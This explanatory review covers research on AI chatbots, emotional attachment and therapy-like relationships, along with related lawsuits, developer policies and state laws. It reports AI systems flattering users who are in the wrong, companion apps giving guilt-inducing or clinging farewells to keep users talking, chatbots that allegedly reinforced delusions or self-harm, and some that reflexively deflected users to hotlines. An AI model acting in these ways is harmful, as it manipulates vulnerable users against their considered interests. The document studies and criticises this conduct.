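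A single reply can't show whether the client returns to the therapeutic work. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by simulating a counsellor and a client, both with GPT-6 Luna. Software tracked the client's alliance with the counsellor, who saw only the conversation and an intake form. When the counsellor system detected a serious rupture, it paused the treatment plan, followed steps much like those human therapists use, and rewrote the plan to fit what the client had said.

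One client, Marcus, was afraid of going to the cinema alone. He became vague when the counsellor pressed him for details, which is a withdrawal rupture. To repair it, the counsellor said, "Your answers got shorter as I asked about specific thoughts". Marcus admitted feeling pushed, and they agreed on a looser way to talk about the fear.

Over 228 sessions, the system detected 97% of serious ruptures and 81% of slight ones, with few false alarms, and it resolved nearly all the serious ones it tried to repair. However, Chai and colleagues had designed the simulated clients to show signs from the 3RS, and their own rules determined when a rupture was over. Real clients hide more, and their recovery doesn't follow set rules. Twenty licensed therapists rated the counsellor's side of the repairs 3.54 out of 5. The study shows that a current model can carry out a repair over several turns when developers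 build a system around it for that purpose, but not that an ordinary chatbot will do so or that the repair would work on a person.

### Apology without repair

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that its plan for her to speak at Monday's meeting is ridiculous. It says she's absolutely right, apologises for pushing her and suggests she skip the meeting. This settles her complaint, but they haven't found out what was wrong with the plan, and she is still afraid of meetings. She has learned that the chatbot gives way when she objects, but not that someone can disagree with her without leaving her. If she were rating the alliance, her score might drop and then recover, and many researchers would record a repair.

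One of Lee's experts described a reply as an attempt to "frantically repair" the relationship only after the client had pointed out the problem. The experts differed on how much agreement is too much. Some thought a client needs agreement right after a rupture, while others said it stops people from examining their own thinking. One suggested letting the client drop a subject for the day while making clear that they would come back to it.

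An apology also means little if nothing changes afterwards. A therapist who admits to pushing a client too hard can push less the next week, but a chatbot may repeat its mistake in the next conversation unless it has stored a note about it. When an update caused the rupture, the apology should come from the company that released the update rather than from the chatbot.

### When a user is at risk

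*Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (Cross, Titov and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evidence suggests language models don't safely manage ruptures when someone is suicidal, psychotic, manic or changing rapidly. A therapist then has to judge how serious the danger is, decide whether to involve others, and keep the person talking, even though they may be angry or pulling away. Whatever restores goodwill fastest may be the wrong response. If a man believes his neighbours are poisoning him and is furious that a chatbot doubts it, agreeing with him would end the quarrel but could make him more dangerous to himself or to them. The paper's reasoning is sound, though it is a viewpoint by clinicians and researchers, not a systematic review.

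The evidence on the other side is weaker. Several of Lee's experts saw nothing risky in the models' replies, but the researchers had built those conversations around signs of rupture rather than emergencies. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had used chatbots in a mental health crisis. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", didn't call and went to sleep. Overall, 16% of respondents simply went to sleep afterwards. The researchers consider this worse than getting help but a sign that the immediate danger had eased. The danger may have eased, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have gone to sleep anyway.

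A single reply can offer the chatbot as support and also press a suicidal user to seek outside help, so *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) codes the two separately. Doing both might keep the user from feeling hung up on. But nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can do this reliably with people in danger, and even Therabot had staff standing by in its trial.

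## How training and product design can exploit attachment

A therapist who uses a patient's feelings to get sex, money or favours exploits the patient, even if the patient agrees, whereas one who handles a rupture badly has made a mistake. Companies can also profit from users' feelings for a chatbot, and the reasons for being strict with therapists help show when this is wrong.

### Why a patient's consent is not enough

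The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) bars psychologists from sexual relationships with current patients and makes no exception for patients who agree. A broader rule, reprinted in SIOP's *APA Ethical Standards Cheat Sheet Bingo*, forbids psychologists from exploiting anyone they have authority over.

Some American states have put similar rules into law. Georgia made sexual contact between psychotherapist and patient a felony, and *CRIMES AND OFFENSES Sexual Offenses*, a law-review note, explains that the patient's consent is no defence. In Minnesota, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of Action for Sexual Exploitation* lets patients sue, along with former patients who were "emotionally dependent" on the therapist, so the law recognises that dependence can outlast treatment. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1990) cited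 rulings from elsewhere that a therapist can commit malpractice simply by letting transference lead to sex.

A patient's consent counts for less here because therapy helps produce the feelings behind it. Suppose Nadia offers to invest in her therapist's business because the therapist is the first person who has never gone silent on her. Her offer is sincere, but her gratitude comes largely from her experience with her father, and the therapist understands this better than she does. In *State v. Leiding*, a criminal case against a therapist, an expert witness for the state testified that patients cannot consent to sex with their therapist because the relationship is unequal and they can't understand the consequences. This was the witness's opinion, not the court's ruling.

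Some psychiatrists doubt that courts should rely on transference. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* points out that many therapists don't use the concept, and that transference, if it exists, also occurs in many settings outside therapy. A standard for chatbots would therefore be better if it didn't depend on proving transference, especially since nobody has run the experiment that would establish it.

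### A test for AI systems

The human standard suggests that an AI system exploits a user's attachment if it uses the attachment for someone else's benefit, or against the user's considered interests. Considered interests are what the user would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. For example, Nadia may want to keep chatting at one in the morning, although she decided at dinner to sleep before Monday's meeting.

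A company can earn money from an attached user and still pass the test, since therapists also charge for their work. If Nadia pays for a chatbot because it helps her prepare for meetings, the company is selling help. But the company is using her attachment to keep her paying if the chatbot tells her how lonely it will be when she tries to cancel. The second half of the test covers cases where nobody gains, such as a chatbot that encourages an attached user to cut off her sister over a misunderstanding.

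The test doesn't require anyone to have intended the result, though intention affects how much blame a company deserves. It also doesn't rule out romance, since people who download a romantic companion aren't there for treatment and may be paying for the romance.

### Training on approval rewards agreement

Developers train models toward the answers people prefer, so even a slight preference for answers that take the user's side can make a model agree too readily, without anyone asking for flattery.

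Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models, most of which developers have since replaced. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to other Reddit users, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

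They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a disapproving version of GPT-4o. After one conversation, those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

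Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The experiments' only evidence of "dependence" is this stated intention after one conversation, which is weak evidence.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report telling the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people being criticized. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

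Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with a neutral model did. Disapproval may therefore explain part of Cheng's result, although the two research teams measured different things.

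Ibrahim and colleagues' main study lasted three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI, and those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became:

- less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7);
- closer to feeling as well understood by the AI as by people (a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56);
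- more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, though they still slightly preferred friends and family.

They did not spend less time with other people. The effects were small, and the researchers had labelled satisfaction an exploratory measure in advance. But the effects come from three weeks of conversations with a model that kept no memory of earlier ones, and some people talk for years to a chatbot that does keep such a memory.

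In a further experiment, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A developer who trained on such choices would get a more sycophantic model and would have some reason to think users were happy with it.

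Neither group of researchers selected people who were attached to a chatbot, so they have shown only that flattery influences people in general. Whether it influences attached users more is unknown, but it seems likely, because someone who confides mainly in one chatbot hears from fewer people who might disagree with the chatbot.

### Rewarding time spent

A company can also train a model, or choose between versions of it, based on how long people talk to it and how often they return. A model that asks about the user's day, brings up a worry from yesterday and claims to have missed them may do well on those measures. In Kirk's trial, warmth increased separation distress even as people's enjoyment of it faded, so a developer who counts return visits could mistake distress for satisfaction.

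In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose assistants already reward engagement over wellbeing. They used interviews, diaries and focus groups to follow 18 Americans who used such assistants for emotional support. Most had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters. One noticed the shift only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The study is good evidence of how reliance develops, but interviews with users can't show what a company measured during training.

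A company's incentive to exploit attachment depends partly on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people use its product, while one that charges a fixed monthly fee earns more by keeping subscribers and spends more on computing for heavy users. A subscription company may therefore care less about how long a user talks each night than about whether she feels able to cancel.

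### Manipulative goodbyes

The clearest evidence of exploitative behaviour comes from how apps respond when users try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found that they did in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, more often in long ones. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

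The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

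To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Another 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app |
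|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

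The companion ignored the goodbye in 3% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because one reply could use several tactics.

The appeal to fear of missing out kept people in the conversation longest, and they stayed out of curiosity, not enjoyment. Among people who kept writing after the companion's manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, as they might to a clingy acquaintance. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because people feel little guilt toward a companion they met 15 minutes earlier.

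In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on attachment. It delays a new user by a minute or so, which is more annoying than harmful. But an attached user might hear "I need you" every night from a companion she loves, and nobody has measured the effect of that.

The ratings also suggest that the market would correct only some of these tactics. People punished begging and restraint, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to drop both. They didn't punish the curiosity message, which was the most effective, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

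### Memory and paid intimacy

An AI companion that remembers a user's sister, her fear of meetings and their shared jokes is more useful to her than one that doesn't. It is also harder to leave, because a rival product would start without those details. Leaving gets harder with every conversation, even if the companion doesn't otherwise improve. Changing therapists is hard for a similar reason, but a therapist can brief a successor.

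Every app in De Freitas's audit except Flourish sold premium add-ons. If a company charges for affection or a longer memory, a user who stops paying may feel that she is making her companion colder or more forgetful. The company would then be charging her to avoid separation distress, which comes close to failing the test. However, De Freitas and colleagues didn't study whether memory or paid features keep users from leaving. Users may also buy extra features simply because they like them, as people do in games.

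### Intended design and side effects

A chatbot's manipulative goodbye can have several causes. The company may instruct its companions to delay users who try to leave, or choose a version of the model because people talked to it for longer. Or the model may have learned from romantic fiction that lovers say "don't go". On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, so the behavior may also come from what a user wrote.

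De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit farewells. Their audit found that replies of this kind are common, and Flourish's record shows that an app can avoid them. But only a company's instructions and internal tests could show that it intended them. Sycophancy is more clearly a side effect, since it can result from training a model on which answers people say they prefer.

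Once a company knows about a side effect, leaving it in place is a choice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it validated them excessively. According to Vecchione and colleagues, the company later acknowledged that it had not considered the problem serious enough to block the launch. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the complaints, but it did so only after users had found the problem.

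### Whether warmth is exploitation

Many users value these relationships, often for good reasons. Vecchione's participants described immediate, cheap support from something that didn't judge them. One had given up on therapy after seeing the price: "I can't pay the $200." Taking the chatbot away would not give these people a therapist. According to Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, a 2026 review in *JMIR Mental Health* warns of addiction-like attachment but also lists short-term reductions in loneliness among the possible benefits.

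Warmth alone doesn't fail the test, and therapists are warm too. In one of Cheng's experiments, a friendly tone didn't change how much the replies convinced people that they were right, so the harm came from the agreement. Warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. Kirk's warmer models were also more sycophantic, so a developer who wants a kind model that will disagree with users has to make a deliberate effort to build one.

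Adults who know that a companion flatters them and want it anyway are a harder case. The rule that overrides a patient's consent protects people who came for treatment, and applying it to everyone who enjoys a companion would be paternalistic. But a user's consent to the relationship doesn't cover everything the company does with it. For example, a man can love his Replika and still object when it makes him feel guilty for going to bed.

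### Lawsuits over emotional harm

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by a wellness app, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product under liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

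In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks. The parties then settled, and in October 2026 Garcia dropped the case permanently, so no court decided whether her allegations were true. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) describes significant revenue struggles as well as lawsuits before the filing.

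Kentucky has also sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) notes that the company has since added safety measures and that he could not reproduce the behaviour.

Newer suits target OpenAI. In one, reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their central allegation is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. This is close to the test for exploitation. The states also allege that the company fosters emotional dependence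 and misleads parents, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to make rules for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. Its reply mostly concerns young people, but the states also allege harm to adults. No court had ruled on the states' claims by late October. The claims rest on consumer-protection law, so the states could win by proving that OpenAI misled customers about safety, without a court deciding whether the company exploited anyone's attachment.

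## How a model can respond to attachment without exploiting it

Therapists use a patient's attachment to help the patient rather than trying to eliminate it. They keep fixed hours and a defined role, stay warm without becoming romantic, take an interest in the patient's feelings and other relationships, consult colleagues, and plan the ending with the patient. Developers can build part of each habit into a chatbot, but the habits also depend on a treatment contract, a supervisor and timed sessions, and most chatbots have none of these.

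### A stable frame

Nadia sees her therapist every Tuesday at four for fifty minutes, and the therapist will never become her friend or business partner. Therapists call these arrangements the frame. Because the therapist's role doesn't change, Nadia can grow close to her without wondering what the therapist will want in return, and the week between sessions gives Nadia time to try things on her own.

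A chatbot can keep a stable role even though it has no office hours. It can be consistently warm, be honest about what it remembers, and remain an adviser when the conversation turns romantic. Developers probably have to build this role into the model, because Kirk's simulated users could easily persuade a model to drop a manner it had only been instructed to adopt. Nobody has tested whether a stable role makes attachment safer.

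The fixed fifty-minute session is harder for a model to copy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should never quit a conversation about mental health. That is sensible when someone is in distress, but it prevents a model from ending the conversation at a set time, as Nadia's therapist does at 4:50 every Tuesday.

Users could set some limits themselves. At dinner, Nadia could ask the chatbot to remind her after midnight that she had wanted to sleep. The reminder would reflect her own considered interests instead of a company's guess about them. The chatbot should remind her without locking her out, because a lockout could be dangerous on a night when she is in real trouble.

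### Warmth without romance

When a patient falls in love with a therapist, the therapist stays kind and doesn't return the feeling. OpenAI wants something similar from its models. If a user feels lonely, the model may say it is sorry and offer to talk, but it must not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it happy, and it must not start flirting.

Kirk's warm models made people sadder to stop using them without improving their emotional health, which is fairly good evidence for this restraint. But the researchers varied jokes, friendliness and claims of feeling together, so we can't tell from the trial which of these a developer should remove. Claims of feeling are the obvious candidate, since a model can be kind without them.

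*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a 2025 post by Joanne Jang of OpenAI, sets the same goal of warmth without a pretended inner life. Jang also acknowledges that a model's behaviour comes partly from design decisions and partly from how those decisions generalise, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A model may therefore behave romantically toward users even if the company that built it decided against this.

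Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role play. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that such role play made up less than 0.1% of conversations, while all emotional uses together made up 2.9%. The analysis excluded fiction, and people who want a romance may choose another product. Sharma and colleagues later found that some users still treated Claude as a romantic partner.

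A therapist who gives in to a patient's romantic feelings can lose her licence. Chatbots aren't licensed, and the company behind a companion app may be selling romantic interaction as its product.

### Curiosity, and whether a model should interpret

If Nadia says she would rather talk to her therapist than to anyone else, the therapist may ask what she gets from their talks that she doesn't get elsewhere. A chatbot can ask the same question if she says this about it, and the answer is useful whether or not transference is involved, since she may know nobody else who is awake at one in the morning.

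An interpretation tells the patient what the feeling means, as in "You expect me to go silent, like your father." The Norwegian trials give little reason for a chatbot to do this, since discussing the therapy relationship seemed to help mainly patients with a history of poor relationships. The researchers had assessed those histories beforehand, but a chatbot can't tell after two evenings of conversation whether a user has such a history.

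The therapists in FEST's comparison group set a better example for chatbots. They kept the discussion to patients' relationships outside therapy, and their patients improved about as much on average. A chatbot could likewise help Nadia notice that she expects both her manager and her sister to withdraw, without suggesting that she expects the same of the chatbot.

A chatbot should be especially careful about interpreting complaints, because they may describe real faults in the product. If Nadia complains that it has forgotten her sister, it probably has. A therapist can check such a complaint against her own memory of the session and any boredom she noticed in herself. If the chatbot interpreted Nadia's complaint, it would be treating a product fault as one of her symptoms. It would do better to admit the lapse and ask whether that bothered her.

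These are inferences from human therapy. The later trial with teenagers had more encouraging results for depression, so chatbots that discuss their relationship with the user may be worth testing, but only with clinicians supervising.

### Support for other relationships

OpenAI bars its models from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. In one of its examples, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because they never understand. The model should acknowledge the frustration and suggest telling the friends about it or talking to someone else the user trusts. It should not agree that people let you down and offer itself in their place.

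Most of the evidence for this rule concerns what may happen without it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with a sycophantic model left people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier over time. But a longitudinal study can't rule out other causes, such as a bereavement that leads someone to a chatbot and leaves them lonelier for months. No trial appears to have tested whether people call a friend when a chatbot encourages them to.

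Such encouragement can also be tactless. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a woman who feared losing her boyfriend and had talked to a chatbot about it. She said she felt sad "because it feels like I don't have anyone else to turn to." Telling her to talk to a friend would only remind her of the problem. A therapist could help her think of someone she has lost touch with, find out whether that person is kind, and ask the next week how the call went. A chatbot with memory could do most of this, but it would know the other person only from her account.

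### Consultation

Therapists take difficult cases to a supervisor or a colleague, especially when they notice that they have begun to enjoy a patient's admiration. Developers consult clinicians too, but mostly in advance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' answers or gave general advice. None of them was following a particular user, as a supervisor would follow a case. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a chatbot that consulted clinicians during a conversation could still get conflicting advice.

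Someone following a user over time might notice signs of attachment that no single message shows. "Goodnight, talk tomorrow" is harmless unless the user has cancelled plans with friends every evening that week to talk to the model. OpenAI has developed summaries that carry safety concerns from one conversation to another, but they cover self-harm and harm to others, not attachment. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also lists long conversations as an area where the company's safeguards need strengthening, and attached users are likely to have many long conversations.

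Having people review conversations would create another problem, since many users confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to find out. For now, the most practical consultant may be the user's own therapist, if they have one. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians on talking with patients about their chatbot use.

### A planned ending

A chatbot can at least let each conversation end by answering "goodnight" with "goodnight". In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest after a hint that the companion had more to say. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in March 2026 that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's replies. The company presented this as an improvement in tone, but such phrases work much like the hint in the experiment.

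Ending the reliance itself is harder. If Nadia now speaks at every meeting, her therapist will ask whether it is time to finish. If she had given a chatbot a goal, it could do the same, for instance by pointing out that she hasn't needed to rehearse for a month. Without a goal, it can't detect that she is done, and its maker has little reason to tell a paying customer so.

Companies also decide when to retire a model. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, compared with about two weeks for GPT-4o. Longer notice gives people more time to save what they want and say goodbye, though nobody has shown that it makes the loss easier.

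### "You are the only one who understands me"

Suppose Nadia has quarrelled with her sister and writes to a chatbot at midnight, "You are the only one who understands me."

A chatbot could tell a user who has quarrelled with her sister, "I do understand you, in a way your sister never has. You don't need people who make you feel small. You have me." This reply exploits her. The chatbot has heard only one side of one quarrel, yet it sets itself above someone she may need, and the company benefits if she comes to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI includes a similar line, "I see you like they never could", among its examples of what a model must not write.

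Or the model could reply, "I'm an AI and can't understand you. Please contact a friend or a mental health professional." This avoids false intimacy, but it is a rejection. Nadia has just said that the people around her don't understand, and the reply offers no help with that. After her father's silences, she may well feel rejected again.

A better reply would be, "It sounds like a relief to say this without anyone arguing. I've only heard your side, though, and only what you've typed. What did you most want your sister to understand tonight?"

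The first sentence takes Nadia's feeling seriously without agreeing that nobody else understands her. The second explains one reason the chatbot is easier to talk to than her sister, which is also a reason not to rely on its judgement. The question treats her sister as someone Nadia wanted something from. The reply leaves out her father. It also offers no advice yet, because the therapists in the study by Lee, Zhong and colleagues most often criticised models for moving to solutions too quickly.

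If she answers that she wanted her sister to ask how the meeting went, the chatbot can help her write a message saying so. If she answers that her sister threatens her, it should ask whether she is safe instead of helping with a message.

OpenAI has published a reply to a user who prefers AI to people. The reply says the model is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then lists what real people can offer, and finally asks what makes talking to the model feel easier. The question is the best part, and it would work better before the list, which comes close to a lecture. The reply also offers to be there "anytime", which no friend can match.

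### "Do you love me?"

Daniel, another invented user, has talked to a general-purpose assistant every evening since his divorce. One night he asks whether it loves him.

A chatbot would exploit Daniel if it replied, "Of course I do. I think about you all day, and I hate it when you leave." An ordinary chatbot produces text when someone writes to it and doesn't spend the day thinking about him. Telling him it hates it when he leaves would also make him feel guilty for going to bed.

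Replying "I am a language model and do not have feelings. Is there anything else I can help you with?" would reject him. The reply is honest about what he is talking to, but it treats a question that probably took courage as a routine query, and he may feel ridiculous and tell nobody.

The chatbot could instead say, "No, I'm an AI, and I don't love you or miss you when you're gone. That doesn't make your feelings silly, and I can see these talks have mattered to you this year. What made you want to ask tonight?"

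The model answers first because a hopeful person could hear a vaguer answer as yes. Therapists often explore such a question before answering it, or never answer it. But a patient already knows what a therapist is, whereas Daniel may not know what a chatbot can do, and delaying the answer would exploit that. Because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, a developer might prefer "I have no good reason to think I feel love," which is more exact but leaves more room for hope.

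If Daniel says this hurts, the chatbot can acknowledge it and keep talking. It shouldn't add, "Perhaps I do love you, in my own way," because that would make him feel better for the evening by taking back the truth it had told him.

OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks whether it is okay to be developing romantic feelings for the model. The approved reply says that such closeness is natural, and okay if it doesn't affect the user's relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. That is kind and sensible, but it doesn't answer Daniel's question of whether the model feels the same.

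On a companion app, Daniel might have asked for a character who loves him, and "I love you" would then be a line in a story he chose. The difficulty comes when he stops role-playing and asks whether the model really loves him. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. Developers could also require honest answers to sincere questions about love, though a model will sometimes misjudge who is sincere.

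### Reminders, breaks and referral

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, presumably so that they are less likely to get attached or be misled. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who doubt that reminders have this effect. Campos-Castillo, quoted in The Independent, thinks people confide in chatbots, and then become attached, partly because they believe something non-human won't judge or tease them. On this view, a reminder would only repeat what drew these users to the chatbot.

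The researchers also think reminders could hurt. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they are lonely may find it painful to read mid-conversation that nobody is there. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, and they want research on how best to deliver reminders. Timed reminders don't adjust to how emotional the conversation is, so they appear at the same point whether the user is planning a holiday or grieving.

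This argument is plausible, but there seems to be no published trial of regular reminders, so their effect is unknown. The nearest evidence is that telling Kleinert's students once that their partner was an AI weakened closeness but didn't prevent it. That experiment lasted only fifteen minutes, so it can't show how a reminder affects a lonely person who has used an AI companion for a year.

There is a good case for telling people that they are talking to an AI at the start and whenever they sincerely ask, because they have a right to know. Repeated reminders need a different justification because they are meant to change how people feel or behave, and someone should first test whether they have that effect.

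The evidence on break prompts is no better. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Teenagers see these reminders more often, and theirs also stress that ChatGPT is an AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. OpenAI's announcements don't include data on how many people take the break, or whether they sleep more or see more of their friends. A prompt based on time alone will also interrupt people doing long practical tasks, such as a tax return.

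Companies know more about whether a model recommends outside help than about whether users get it. OpenAI reports how often the model's replies follow its guidelines, but a user can receive an ideal referral and never act on it. A hotline number is also the wrong referral for someone who is attached but not in danger. A relative, a club or an old friend would usually help more.

### What developers have asked of their models, and with what results

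OpenAI has published the most detail. In October 2025 it added the section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, and its summaries of later revisions mention no change to these rules for adults. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do.

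The rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, call itself their friend, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. For users of all ages, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rules out encouraging "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

Anthropic relies more on general principles. *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell with large parts by Joe Carlsmith, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It allows people to rely on Claude for emotional support, provided that Claude also helps them find support elsewhere. Claude should also consider whether a person would, on reflection, endorse that reliance, which is close to the idea of considered interests in the test for exploitation. Using general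 principles gives Claude more room to judge each case, but makes it harder for outsiders to say when Claude has broken a rule.

The best published results come from OpenAI's update of GPT-5 in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. It measured the model's replies in three ways:

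- In real conversations, it estimated that replies broke its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often than before the update.
- In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, software judged that 97% of the new model's replies met the guidelines, compared with 50% for the August version of GPT-5.
- In a sample of 507 replies to difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

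The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated grading, in which failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of about 94%. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results needn't match. But OpenAI also trained the model on its guidelines, so a test that grades replies by those guidelines may overstate how well the model does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows much larger gains in emotional reliance and mental health than in categories such as harassment, where the earlier model's scores were already higher.

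In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled teenagers' emotional reliance better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, again in deliberately difficult conversations. All these results measure what models write, not whether users became less dependent or saw more of other people.

### Companion-chatbot laws

At least two American states had companion-chatbot laws in force in December 2026. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires companies to detect signs that a user may be suicidal or self-harming, refer that user to crisis services, and regularly disclose that the companion is an AI. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

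California's law followed on 1 January 2026 and also covers disclosure and suicide risk. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. Companies must start sending annual reports to the state in July 2027.

| State | Subject of the law | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Companion chatbots | 5 November 2025 |
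| California | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI and mental health | 1 July 2026 |
| Oregon | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho | Safety of conversational AI | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | Safety of conversational AI | 1 July 2027 |

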